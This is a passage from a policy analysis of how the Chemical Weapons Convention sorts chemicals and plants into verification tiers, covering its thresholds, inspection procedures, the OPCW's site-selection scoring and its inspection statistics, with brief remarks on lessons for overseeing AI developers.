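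Italy had a point, and it applies well beyond this list. Selecting chemicals by a single measured property looks objective but captures many that would make poor weapons. According to Bernauer, the fourth schedule entered the rolling text in 1987, lost its number in 1988, and was reduced in 1989 to a new part of Schedule 2 with one agreed chemical, amiton, a relative of the VX nerve agents.

### Plants that could make weapons

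Dropping the fourth schedule left unresolved how to handle plants that could make chemical weapons but made only unlisted chemicals, since such plants would not be inspected under any of the three schedules.

West Germany proposed "ad hoc checks" in 1988. Each country would give the inspectorate a register of its larger chemical plants, and the inspectorate would choose some at random for visits of a few hours, just long enough to establish that nobody was making undeclared listed chemicals. West Germany tried this at a plant in June 1989 and reported that it worked. Critics replied that random choice could send inspectors to many irrelevant plants, that letting the inspectorate choose its own targets would raise doubts about its neutrality, and that a secret plant wouldn't be on the register. Britain suggested instead that governments request the visits, up to a quota, at any site, civilian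 or military. Some delegations thought this was too much like a challenge inspection.

Technical experts also tried to define a capable plant through a formula for "production capacity", but several years later the committee still had not agreed on a definition. Negotiators then turned to what a plant was actually producing as evidence of what else it could produce. This approach succeeded because a government can count tonnes of product far more easily than it can judge a plant's potential.

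By 1992 the delegations had slogans for their positions. Some wanted "deep and narrow" inspections, others "broad and shallow" ones, and others "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". The committee's chairman that year, Adolf von Wagner of Germany, concluded that they might never settle the matter in theory and that falling back on the least anyone would accept could harm the treaty. His draft of June 1992 therefore created the class now known as other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

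The class covers many sites but subjects each to light scrutiny. A site falls into it if its output exceeds a set tonnage, and the threshold is lower for plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many of the scheduled agents. Inspectors would concentrate on those plants and have only limited access. To win over the doubters, the chairman delayed the inspections until the fourth year after the treaty took effect, and let the members decide otherwise in the third year based on experience. In 1992, governments therefore had to agree only to compile a list of sites.

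Several countries were still unhappy, though neither China nor Iran blocked the text. China said that the draft covered an extremely large number of plants with no connection to chemical weapons, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). Iran complained that the draft had replaced a well-defined, risk-based system with one that covered almost every chemical plant, and that developing countries would eventually pay for this through higher prices.

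### Risk or bargaining?

Iran's complaint raises the question of whether the tiers reflect risk or mostly reflect who gave way in the summer of 1992. If they mostly reflect those concessions, they are a less useful precedent for sorting other technologies by danger.

The best evidence that the chemicals were sorted by risk is how little the lists changed between the August 1989 draft and the treaty that governments signed. Of the thirteen entries on the draft Schedule 1, only BZ and one precursor, pinacolyl alcohol, moved to a lower schedule. Schedule 2 kept all eleven of its precursor entries, and Schedule 3 kept all fourteen of its chemicals and gained three more. The final bargaining was intense, but it shifted only a few chemicals near the boundaries. Sarin was never a candidate for Schedule 2, and phosgene was on Schedule 3 throughout.

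This isn't conclusive, because the 1989 draft came out of five years of negotiation and some deals could have been settled early. A footnote in the draft also suggests that the criteria sometimes followed the list. According to the footnote, the toxicity figures might need slight changes after laboratory measurements so that sulfur mustard would still fall in the top category. Delegates already knew that mustard belonged there because of its record in war, and they were ready to adjust the threshold to include it. That is a sensible way to treat a proven weapon, but it means that the threshold didn't determine mustard's category.

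Delegations traded a chemical's place on the schedules against the duties attached to it. Most of the evidence for this bargaining comes from the chairman's own note. One proposal would have deleted six chemicals from Schedule 3. Two of them were precursors of nitrogen mustards, and some delegations thought these precursors dangerous enough for Schedule 2. Under the compromise, the two precursors stayed on Schedule 3, and three other chemicals, which already had exemptions from Schedule 2, were removed from the schedules entirely. According to the note, this deal should be considered together with another, under which companies that only consume Schedule 3 chemicals don't have to declare them.

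Iran said that three chemicals with vast everyday uses had been added to Schedule 3 at the last stage "with no justification". These must be the ethanolamines, since they are the only three on the final list that were missing in 1989. They are used in detergents, coatings and personal care products. Iran's objection to the timing is fair, but its objection about justification is weaker. All three are precursors of nitrogen mustards, which are on Schedule 1, and a footnote in the 1989 draft had already noted the gap and suggested these chemicals to fill it.

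Politics shaped the OCPF class more than it shaped the schedules. The class was partly justified by risk, because versatile plants can change what they make, but its breadth also served a trade bargain. Developing countries wanted an end to export restrictions on chemicals between members, and the chairman argued that wide inspection would build the confidence needed to relax them. Leaving it out, he wrote, would be "politically very unfortunate". Inspections were to begin in the fourth year, which chemistry can hardly explain, though it can explain why plants making phosphorus compounds deserve more attention than those that don't.

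On balance, risk determined the order of the three schedules, and negotiation determined the boundaries between them. Some of that negotiation was legitimate even by the standard of risk, because commercial use is one of the official criteria and the governments and companies with a commercial stake knew the most about it. A delegation that said a chemical was too widely used for Schedule 2 was defending its industry, but it was also supplying information that the guidelines called for. The record seldom shows whether the information or the industry's interests persuaded other delegations.

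## What each tier must declare and allow

Negotiators disagreed over whether thiodiglycol belonged on Schedule 2 or Schedule 3, which would determine the rules for declaring and inspecting sites that handled it. It went on Schedule 2, so a government must declare any site with a plant that makes or uses more than a tonne of it in a year. Schedule 3 would have required declarations only for production, above 30 tonnes a year, so a government would not have had to declare an ink factory that only used the chemical.

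The Convention's Verification Annex sets out the duties for each tier in a separate part. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* covers Schedule 1, Part VII covers Schedule 2, Part VIII covers Schedule 3 and Part IX covers OCPFs. The table gives their main figures. Tonnages and visit limits are per year. A facility agreement is a written agreement between a government and the OPCW on how inspectors will work at a particular site.

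| Tier | Ban or cap | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Notice | Longest inspection | Limit on visits | Facility agreement | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | One tonne per country, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective use only | Any amount at the main facility or the protective one; 100 g elsewhere | Same as for declaration | 24 hours before landing (72 for a first inspection) | None set | None set | Required | Members only, with 30 days' notice to the OPCW and no passing on to a third country |
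| Schedule 2 | None | 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of other toxic chemicals, 1 tonne of precursors | 10 kg, 1 tonne, 10 tonnes | 48 hours before reaching the site | 96 hours | Two per site | Required unless both sides agree to do without | Members only |
| Schedule 3 | None | 30 tonnes produced | 200 tonnes produced | 120 hours before reaching the site | 24 hours | Two per site, and a national cap shared with OCPFs | Only if the inspected country asks | Non-members must certify the end use |
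| OCPFs | None | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours before reaching the site | 24 hours | Two per site, and the shared national cap | Only if the inspected country asks | No rules |

### How each set of rules works

Schedule 1 is the only tier that limits how much a country may have. A member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility" that the government has approved, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres.

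A country may also approve one other site to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and further sites to make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. Research and medical laboratories that make less than 100 g a year are exempt from international declaration and inspection, even though these chemicals are in the strictest tier.

Britain licenses those smaller users. Anyone who wants to make, hold or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, with a few exemptions for things like diagnostic kits. According to the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, officials visit the laboratory, check that the type and quantity of the chemical fit its stated purpose, and set a maximum the holder may keep. These steps apply the general-purpose criterion to each laboratory individually. Eleven organisations received licences in 2025, and only two could produce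 the chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

When a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border, both governments must tell the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand. Members later relaxed this rule for saxitoxin, because hospitals need tiny amounts of it for diagnosis. For 5 milligrams or less, a government can now give notice at the time of transfer.

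Schedule 2 has no cap on quantity, but unlike Schedule 3 it covers companies that process or consume a chemical as well as those that make it. For every Schedule 2 chemical, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold.

For OCPFs, the 200-tonne threshold applies to a site's total output of relevant chemicals, while the 30-tonne threshold applies to a single chemical at a single plant. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies, explains that polymers don't count and that sites making only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt. An oil refinery whose only organic products are hydrocarbons is therefore exempt, however large it is.

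Governments agreed on the thresholds for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPFs in 1992, and none of the later amendments listed in the OPCW's consolidated treaty text changes them.

### One plant at three sizes

Suppose a British company makes a Schedule 2 precursor at a single plant, and its output grows from 0.5 tonnes a year to 5 and then to 50.

At 0.5 tonnes, the plant is below the one-tonne declaration threshold, but the company still has to report. The Convention requires each government to give the OPCW national totals for every Schedule 2 chemical, and Britain compiles its totals from company figures for any quantity, however small. Inspectors do not routinely visit sites that file only this kind of report. The ban on trade with non-members applies even at this quantity, although Britain exempts some weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods.

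At 5 tonnes, the government must declare the site itself. If the company expects to make more than a tonne next year, the declaration is due at least 60 days before the year begins. It must identify the plant and the building, and state the plant's production capacity, whether the equipment is dedicated to this chemical or can make others, how much the company expects to make and when, and what the chemical is for. The government then has 90 days after the year ends to report what the plant made. If the company decides on extra production partway through the year, the government must declare the addition at least five days before that production starts. Routine inspections begin above 10 tonnes, so the site is not yet subject to them.

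Inspectors can visit the site at 50 tonnes, since it becomes eligible for inspection as soon as the company forecasts more than 10 tonnes. It stays eligible for three calendar years after output falls back. Part VII sets the deadline for the first inspection at one year after the activity is first declared. That deadline suits a new plant better than this one, which the government had already declared at 5 tonnes. The two sides then have 90 days after the first inspection to conclude a facility agreement, unless they agree they don't need one.

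There are no further thresholds above 10 tonnes, so a plant making 5,000 tonnes has the same legal duties as one making 50. But on the first visit, inspectors assess how much risk the site poses, based on factors such as the toxicity of its chemicals, how much it stores, its capacity, and how easily it could switch to making toxic chemicals. Their assessment affects how often they return and how closely they look.

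The same 50 tonnes would be treated differently in another tier. The government would have to declare a site making 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, or of an unlisted chemical containing phosphorus, but inspectors could not routinely visit it. The government would not have to declare a site whose only product was 50 tonnes of an unlisted organic chemical without phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Fifty tonnes of a Schedule 1 chemical would be 50 times the limit for the whole country.

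### What "verification intensity" covers

The rules vary at least five things separately: who must report, how likely a visit is, how much warning the site gets, how long inspectors stay, and what they may see. A single scale of "verification intensity" that runs from high at Schedule 1 to low at OCPFs therefore can't fully describe them.

Reporting thresholds rise from a kilogram of BZ to 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals, but the number of organisations reporting doesn't fall proportionately, because the lower tiers cover much more common activities. In 2025, one British organisation filed a full declaration for Schedule 1, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals. Another 253 reported smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, or trade in them, for the national totals.

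Declarations become less detailed at the lower tiers. A Schedule 2 site declares exact quantities. A Schedule 3 site gives only a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, though it must state the purpose of production. An OCPF also gives a range, along with its main activities and the approximate number of plants, but makes no forecast for the coming year.

Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold is due a first inspection and then further ones. The Secretariat instead selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs at random, with weights for geographical spread and for what it knows about each site. For OCPFs, the treaty also allows a weight for proposals from member governments.

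Under the lottery, the number of inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined is limited to three plus 5% of the number it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 20 such sites can receive four inspections, or one for every five sites. A country with 340 reaches the maximum of 20, or one for every 17 sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive only one for every 50. A site's highest possible chance of inspection therefore depends partly on how many other sites the country has, which is unrelated to how dangerous any of them is. India reached the maximum of 20 inspections in both 2014 and 2017, according to the National Authority CWC's *Verification*.

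**How much warning the site gets.** Schedule 1 facilities get one day's notice, Schedule 2 plants get two, and Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs get five. Schedule 1 notice runs until the team lands, under Part III of the annex, while Schedule 2 notice runs until the team reaches the site. The team can take up to 12 hours to get there from the airport, so a Schedule 1 facility may have 36 hours to prepare, against 48 for a Schedule 2 plant. A first inspection under Schedule 1 requires 72 hours' notice before landing, which is more than a Schedule 2 site is entitled to.

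Inspectors can stay with no fixed time limit in the top tier, for up to 96 hours in the second, and for up to 24 hours in the two lowest. The inspected country can agree to an extension in any tier.

Inspectors can visit a single Schedule 2 site twice a year for up to 96 hours each time, or 192 hours in total. A country with 100 Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs can receive eight inspections a year of up to 24 hours each. That is also 192 hours, but it is the total for all 100 sites. These are legal limits, and actual inspection time may be lower.

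**What inspectors may see.** At a Schedule 2 site, the company must provide records as appropriate, and the treaty provides for sampling to check for undeclared listed chemicals. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, inspectors see records if the inspected country agrees that this would help, sampling is optional, and sending a sample to an outside laboratory needs the country's consent. At OCPFs, the government can also restrict access, even to the plants that made the site declarable.

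British practice is stricter than the treaty text. The UK government tells companies in every tier to have their production records ready, and it can prosecute those that fail to keep adequate records. A national authority can therefore require some of the access that the treaty leaves to negotiation.

Inspections of Schedule 2 sites, Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs all include the same search for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Under Part VII, inspections of Schedule 2 sites also aim to check that nobody diverts the declared chemicals to weapons. Part VIII sets no such aim for Schedule 3, so under the treaty an inspection of a phosgene plant is mainly a search for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. In Britain, though, inspectors' mandates generally include checking for diversion as well.

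### From the first phone call to the final report

Suppose the OPCW picks the 50-tonne plant for inspection. The British national authority must acknowledge the notice within an hour, and telephones the company straight away. It then assembles an escort, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. In India, an advance team of officials goes to the site to help the company prepare its briefing.

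At the airport, the inspectors hand over their mandate, a document signed by the Director-General that names the site, the team and the aims of the inspection. Their equipment travels in sealed bags, which the escort opens. At the plant, the company's briefing usually takes only an hour. The company must also provide a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it.

The team then agrees a plan with the company and walks through the site. It typically asks to see the production line, control rooms, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment, disused plants and the first-aid room. Inspectors may not operate anything themselves, so they ask the staff to run a process, take a photograph or draw a sample. Under Part II of the annex, they may interview any employee with a government official present. The official can object to a question as irrelevant, but the inspectors can record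 a refusal in their report.

Inspectors then review the site's records, covering the previous three calendar years and the current year to date for a Schedule 2 site, but one previous year for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The main check is a mass balance, which tests whether the amount of chemical coming in matches the amount going out. If the plant began the year with 2 tonnes in stock, made 50, bought none and ended with 4, the inspectors look for the other 48 tonnes in sales invoices, delivery notes, production logs and waste records. For OCPFs, they check only the total that the site produced.

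Inspectors occasionally take samples, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Sampling usually adds two inspectors to the team, who analyse the samples on site where possible. If samples have to leave the site, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must test them.

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team gives its preliminary findings to the company and the escort. The company and escort can point out errors or sensitive details in the draft before both sides sign it. Back in The Hague, the team leader discusses the findings with supervisors and may revise the report. The treaty allows 10 days for the final version, though it usually takes about two weeks, according to the British guide. The report, with any comments from the inspected government, must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

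Small errors, such as an outdated company name or the wrong number of plants, are common, and the company normally corrects them in its next declaration. A more serious problem, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure, becomes an "issue requiring further attention", which the government must follow up.

The most serious category is an "uncertainty". Inspectors can record one without finding anything illegal, if missing records prevent a mass balance or if they don't get enough access to rule out Schedule 1 production. The Director-General must then ask the government for an explanation and, if the doubt remains, inform the Executive Council. The site therefore carries much of the burden of showing that it complies. Uncertainties are very rare, according to the British guide.

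### Protecting trade secrets

A chemical company may have good reasons unrelated to weapons to worry about foreign inspectors, who could learn about a new process, a customer list or a plant's true capacity.

A member government can reject any inspector on the OPCW's list without giving a reason, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the inspection team.

On site, the main protection is managed access, which means negotiating what inspectors see and how they see it. Under Part X of the annex, staff can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain areas. Part X also allows random selective access, in which the inspectors choose, for example, one building or filing cabinet out of many. The company exposes only part of what it has, but because it can't predict which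 part, the sample gives the inspectors some evidence about the rest.

Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, a government may protect secrets only if it still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance. The British guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests.

Inspectors must also take away as little confidential material as they can, and within the OPCW only staff who need it may see it, according to the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) explains that a document's sensitivity depends partly on the possible damage to a company. In Britain, the company has a say in how the OPCW classifies the inspection report, and before the inspectors leave, officials check that they have erased their computer drives. Unauthorised disclosure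 is a criminal offence there, with narrow exceptions.

On request, the Secretariat gives other member governments a list of declared sites with their names, addresses and main activities, and the names of any scheduled chemicals. The list leaves out production figures and plant capacity, so a competitor's government can find out that a factory makes thiodiglycol, but not how much.

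## Whether inspection effort has followed risk

The OPCW inspects well below most of the limits the treaty sets. The treaty allows up to two visits a year to each Schedule 2 site, for example, but in 2024 the OPCW visited fewer than one in five of those sites. Whether inspection follows risk therefore depends less on the treaty text than on how the OPCW divides its visits among sites.

The OPCW (2025) reported 200 industry inspections in 2024 and the number of inspector-days (one inspector working for one day) spent on each tier. The table compares those figures with the number of sites above the inspection threshold at the end of the year. The rates and averages are calculated by dividing these figures.

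| Tier | Sites open to inspection | Visits | Share visited | Implied interval between visits | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per visit | Inspector-days per site | Share of all inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years | 229 | 21 | 8.2 | 10% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years | 755 | 18 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 37 years | 98 | 10 | 0.26 | 4% |
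| OCPFs | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 32 years | 1,141 | 8 | 0.26 | 51% |

The intervals reflect only one year's pace of inspections. Inspectors return to some sites before visiting others, so a particular plant may wait much less or much more than 32 years.

### Steep at the top, flat at the bottom

The average Schedule 1 facility received about 32 times as many inspector-days in 2024 as the average OCPF, and the average Schedule 2 site received about 13 times as many. Most of the difference comes from how often inspectors visit. A Schedule 1 inspection takes two and a half times as many inspector-days as an OCPF inspection, but a Schedule 1 facility is almost 13 times as likely to be inspected in a given year.

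Inspection effort was no higher for Schedule 3 sites than for OCPFs, at about a quarter of an inspector-day per site in both tiers. Inspectors visited a slightly smaller share of Schedule 3 sites, such as phosgene plants, than of OCPFs, such as plants making unlisted paint ingredients, but the Schedule 3 visits were slightly longer.

Part of the explanation is how the OPCW counts visits. Some sites fall into more than one tier. Under a method that dates from 2014, if inspectors have already visited a Schedule 3 site under another tier's rules, the OPCW counts it as visited when drawing its sample, which makes another visit less likely. Inspectors may therefore have recently visited a Schedule 2 plant on the same site as a Schedule 3 plant, so 37 years overstates how long such a site goes without a visit.

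There is also a reasonable argument that the two tiers should get equal inspection effort. Inspectors at both are mainly looking for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and a versatile plant that makes small batches of many products may be better suited to making those than a plant built to make one bulk commodity. But this argument doesn't cover the risk that someone diverts the phosgene itself, which is the reason phosgene is on a schedule.

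Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs weren't always inspected at similar rates. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), written by two OPCW officials, gives the budgeted split for 2015, when the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections: 11 for Schedule 1, 42 for Schedule 2, 19 for Schedule 3 and 169 for OCPFs. The 2024 total was 41 lower, and the whole cut fell on the two lightest tiers, with nine fewer inspections of Schedule 3 sites and 32 fewer of OCPFs. If the OPCW had kept to the 2015 split, it would have visited 5.1% of the Schedule 3 sites open to inspection in 2024, compared with 3.8% of OCPFs.

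The shift continued in 2025. The total was again 200, but Schedule 2 visits rose to 49 and OCPF visits fell to 130, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The top two tiers' share of visits rose from 22% in the 2015 budget to 30% in 2025. When money or time ran short, the OPCW protected the tiers that the treaty treats as most dangerous, as a risk-based system should. But it also nearly halved visits to Schedule 3, a tier that was already small.

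### Why the lightest tier takes half the effort

OCPFs are the lightest tier, but they account for slightly more than half of all industry inspector-days. They make up 88% of the sites open to inspection, so even very little inspection per site adds up to a lot of work. If inspector-days had been divided equally among all sites, OCPFs would have received about 1,950 instead of 1,141.

The OPCW could visit all 28 Schedule 1 facilities every year, but this would take about 350 more inspector-days, as much work as 42 OCPF visits. It isn't obvious that this would be a good trade. The 28 facilities are small and government-approved, and inspectors already visit each one every two or three years, so they would probably learn little from another visit. Cutting OCPF visits by almost a third would give thousands of plants even less reason to expect one.

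It is harder to say whether 13 to 1 is the right ratio between a Schedule 2 site and an OCPF. That depends on how much more likely a Schedule 2 site is to be misused and how much worse the misuse would be. The ratio is a judgement that nobody has been able to test against inspection results, because inspectors would need a fair number of confirmed violations in each tier to compare the rates.

### How a plant's number comes up

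Inspectors can reach only about 3% of OCPFs in a year, so it matters a great deal how those sites are chosen. When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a country, giving each an equal chance, and then picked a site within it. The only plant in one country was therefore 500 times as likely to be picked as any one plant in a country with 500, whatever it made.

Later methods take into account how many sites a country has and how relevant each one is. The current method dates from 2012, and the OPCW adjusted it in 2019. It ranks sites by a relevance score called A15, which Gulay and Forman set out as a product of five factors, N^1.5 × M × G × P × A:

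- N is the number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals
- M reflects the range in which the site's production falls
- G reflects the site's main activities, by product group
- P depends on whether the site has a plant making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine
- A depends on whether inspectors have been there before

The power of 1.5 means that a site with four plants scores eight times as high as an otherwise identical site with one. Because the factors multiply, sites that rate highly on several of them score far higher than the rest. The OPCW counts a score of 100 or more as high relevance and a score below 10 as low.

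Three of the factors (N, M and P) measure size and chemistry, and G comes closest to describing what the equipment can do. None of them concerns intent. The score is a guess at capability based on information that governments already declare, and the choice of inputs was partly political. The method's stated aim was to target visits better without asking governments to declare anything more. Relying on existing declarations made the score easy to produce and acceptable, but it also means that a large, unremarkable site can outrank a small, very adaptable one.

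The OPCW then ranks the uninspected sites within each country and puts the top third into Pool A, the middle third into Pool B and the bottom third into Pool C. It merges these national pools into three worldwide ones. A fourth pool, Pool D, holds sites already inspected.

For 2015, the OPCW reserved 20% of its 169 OCPF visits, or 34, for Pool D. It drew the other 135 from Pool A (85%, or roughly 115 visits), Pool B (10%, or roughly 13) and Pool C (5%, or roughly 7). Before the draw, staff check the data and run several simulations to see how visits would be spread. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection.

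Because sites are ranked within each country, the pools favour each country's most relevant sites, which aren't necessarily the most relevant in the world. If a country has three unvisited sites that score 2, 3 and 5, the site that scores 5 goes into Pool A because it is in its country's top third. In a country with 300 unvisited sites, a site that scores 90 but ranks 150th goes into Pool B, where its chance of a visit is far lower.

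### How well the targeting works

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives the clearest measure of whether inspections followed risk. High-relevance sites made up 22% of the OCPFs open to inspection in 2022 and would have received 40% of the visits under a notional plan of 162, the number budgeted for 2021. The Secretariat used that number because it thought the 110 visits budgeted for 2022 would give a misleading picture.

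On those figures, a high-relevance site was a little over twice as likely to be selected as any other OCPF. If the same proportions held in 2024, inspectors would have visited each high-relevance site about once every 18 years on average and each remaining OCPF about once every 42. Inspection rates therefore differ within the lightest tier too, but by much less than the 13-to-1 gap between that tier and Schedule 2.

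Nearly all of this targeting comes from the pools. Within a pool, the Secretariat found, the score had little or no effect on which sites were selected. The figures for Pool A are worse than that suggests:

| Relevance of site | Share of Pool A, 2022 | Share of visits planned in Pool A, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Low (below 10) | 14% | 25% |
| Medium (10 to 100) | 49% | 33% |
| High (100 or more) | 37% | 42% |

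Relative to its size, the low-relevance group received the most attention of the three. The 2021 plan shows almost the same pattern, so it probably isn't due to chance in a single draw. The most likely cause is geography. A country with only a few plants, none of them very relevant, still has its most relevant one in Pool A, and the method is also designed to spread visits across countries.

The Secretariat nonetheless concluded that the method met its goals, which is defensible if the goal was to improve on random selection. But the OPCW used its five-factor formula mainly to sort sites into three groups, and a much cruder measure might have done nearly as well. Anyone designing a risk score for AI developers could make the same mistake, since a finely graded score achieves little unless the rules for choosing whom to inspect use those gradations.

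### Geography and the national cap

Geography influences the choice of inspection sites by design. In 2011 the Executive Council adopted guidelines under which sites that inspectors have never visited should have priority. No country with inspectable sites should go more than about eight years between industry inspections, and at least half of those countries, preferably 60%, should receive one each year. The plan for 2022 covered 42 of 79 countries, or 53%. Asia and the Western group of countries had about 90% of the OCPFs and were due 83% of the visits, so the other regions were due somewhat more visits than their share of OCPFs.

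Spreading inspections across countries is easy to criticise on grounds of risk, because it sends inspectors to unremarkable plants before more relevant ones. But it can also be defended on those grounds, because the Convention binds governments, and a government that wanted a weapons programme could be anywhere, including a country with four chemical plants. If inspectors went only where the biggest and most complex sites are, they would never visit most members. Large chemical producers might also be less willing to accept inspections that nobody else faced.

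The national cap is harder to defend on those grounds. When the draw picks more Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in one country than the treaty allows, the surplus visits go to other countries. The Secretariat measured the effect by correlating the number of sites in each country with the number of visits, where a correlation of 1 would mean that visits rise exactly in step with sites. The correlation was 0.98 for the sites that the 2022 draw selected, but 0.89 for the visits planned after the cap had taken effect.

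The cap also conflicts with the priority for unvisited sites. By 2022, three-quarters of the countries with OCPFs had few or no unvisited ones left, and the Secretariat expected that within a few years only four or five countries would still have many. Those countries are the most likely to be at the cap. As unvisited sites elsewhere run out, inspectors will have to make more repeat visits in small countries before they have finished first visits in the largest ones.

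### What inspectors found

In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious category of finding. Eleven of the 200 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, the inspectors recommended that the government supply more information in its declarations. Three more visits, all to OCPFs, turned out to be unnecessary because declaration errors had led to the selection of sites that were not subject to inspection.

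In 2024, inspectors took and analysed chemical samples during six inspections. At the other 97% of inspected sites, they relied on records, interviews and what they could see. There were 11 inspections with sampling in each of 2015 and 2016. The number fell gradually to six in 2019, and there were only two in total from 2020 to 2023.

Trade data had far more problems than the inspection reports. When a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical moves between two members, both governments report the transfer, and the OPCW compares the two reports. For 2023, members declared 1,613 such transfers, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The reports did not match for 567 of these (70%), which involved 89 countries.

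A mismatch is not evidence that anything went missing, since it could arise when a cargo leaves port in December and arrives in January, or when two customs offices classify the same mixture differently. But if someone did divert a shipment, the first sign might well be a mismatch, and it would be one of several hundred. The OPCW follows up with the governments concerned, but as long as most large transfers fail to match, the trade figures can't be much help in detecting diversion.

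Governments can report better data, as they do for Schedule 1. Members declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and both the sending and receiving governments had notified and declared 28 of them. It probably helps that there are so few transfers and that both governments must tell the OPCW before the chemical moves. Data quality thus falls in the lower tiers, much as the inspection rate does. This is tolerable for chemicals with large civilian markets (members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals alone), but it gives inspectors less information about the tiers they visit least.

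Late paperwork is a smaller problem. Of the 102 members that submitted declarations on their past activities, 76 did so on time. Governments had updated the entries for 99.5% of OCPFs.

### What a clean record is worth

A year of 200 inspections without a formal uncertainty could mean that the prospect of inspection deters cheating, that chemical companies had no wish to make weapons anyway, or that inspectors would not have noticed cheating if it had occurred.

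A single year in which inspectors find no violations is weak evidence against even fairly common cheating. Suppose that 1% of the 4,441 OCPFs, about 44 sites, were breaking the rules, and that inspectors always spotted a violation when they visited. If the OPCW chose 137 sites at random, it would still miss all 44 about a quarter of the time. If inspectors spotted only half of the violations at the sites they visited, they would find none about half the time.

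A long record is stronger evidence. Uncertainties have been very rare across almost 5,000 industry inspections. If 1% of sites had been cheating in ways that inspectors could detect, they would have found dozens of cases. But the record limits only the product of two unknowns, the share of sites that cheat and the chance that a visit would expose them. If that chance is close to zero, the share can't be estimated from clean visits, however many there are.

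Deterrence is most believable in the upper tiers. At 2024 rates, and assuming each year's selection is independent, a Schedule 2 site has about an 87% chance of at least one visit in ten years, so its manager has to assume that inspectors will come. The chance for an OCPF is about 27%, low enough that a manager could reasonably bet against a visit.

The pandemic offers a rough test of whether plants comply mainly because they fear inspection. Inspections fell from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, so the chance of a visit dropped by about two-thirds. If so, one might expect inspectors to have found more problems once they returned in numbers, but they recorded no uncertainties in 2024. This is only weak evidence against deterrence as the main explanation, because everyone knew that visits would resume, and because a violation that inspectors could not have detected in 2019 would have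 been no easier to detect in 2024.

Inspections may be weak at detecting violations because visits to the lower tiers last a day at most, sampling is rare, and the company supplies most of the records. Still, inspectors asked for better declarations in more than half of their visits and raised more serious issues in 11. This shows they can find errors that nobody is trying to hide, but it is much weaker evidence that they can find violations that someone is hiding.

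Honest industry is probably the best explanation for most of the clean inspection record. A company that makes pesticides or dyes has nothing to gain from also producing nerve agent and a great deal to lose. Most of the chemical weapons programmes that inspectors have dealt with belonged to governments, which have little reason to put one in a plant they have declared to the OPCW. If this is right, the true rate of violations at declared sites is close to zero, and the record would be clean whether inspections were excellent or mediocre.

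The visits are still useful because they correct the declarations on which everything else depends and give each member some evidence that its neighbours' large plants are what those neighbours claim. But because the record has three possible explanations, it is poor evidence of how inspectors would fare against a determined cheat. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem, since after ten uneventful years it could not tell from its own reports which explanation was true.

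### The argument over 241 inspections

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. After the pandemic low, the number recovered to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023, and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2025, the OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027.

India wanted 241 inspections in both years. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, its October 2025 statement to the Executive Council, India argued that this number would still fit within "zero nominal growth", a budget that does not rise in cash terms. At the conference the next month, India (2025) added that 241 had been normal until a few years earlier, so returning to it would be "a restoration" and not an increase. It also said that keeping to 241 would uphold a decision members had made in 2023. Britain took the same side in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive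 Council of the OPCW*.

The budget gives India's financial argument some support. Between 2026 and 2027, planned spending on verification rises from €33.2 million to €34.2 million, while the total budget falls slightly to €82 million. Members evidently thought they could pay for 31 more inspections without a larger budget, though the 2027 figures were preliminary. India also has an interest of its own, because in years when it reaches its national cap, any extra visits to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs would go to other countries.

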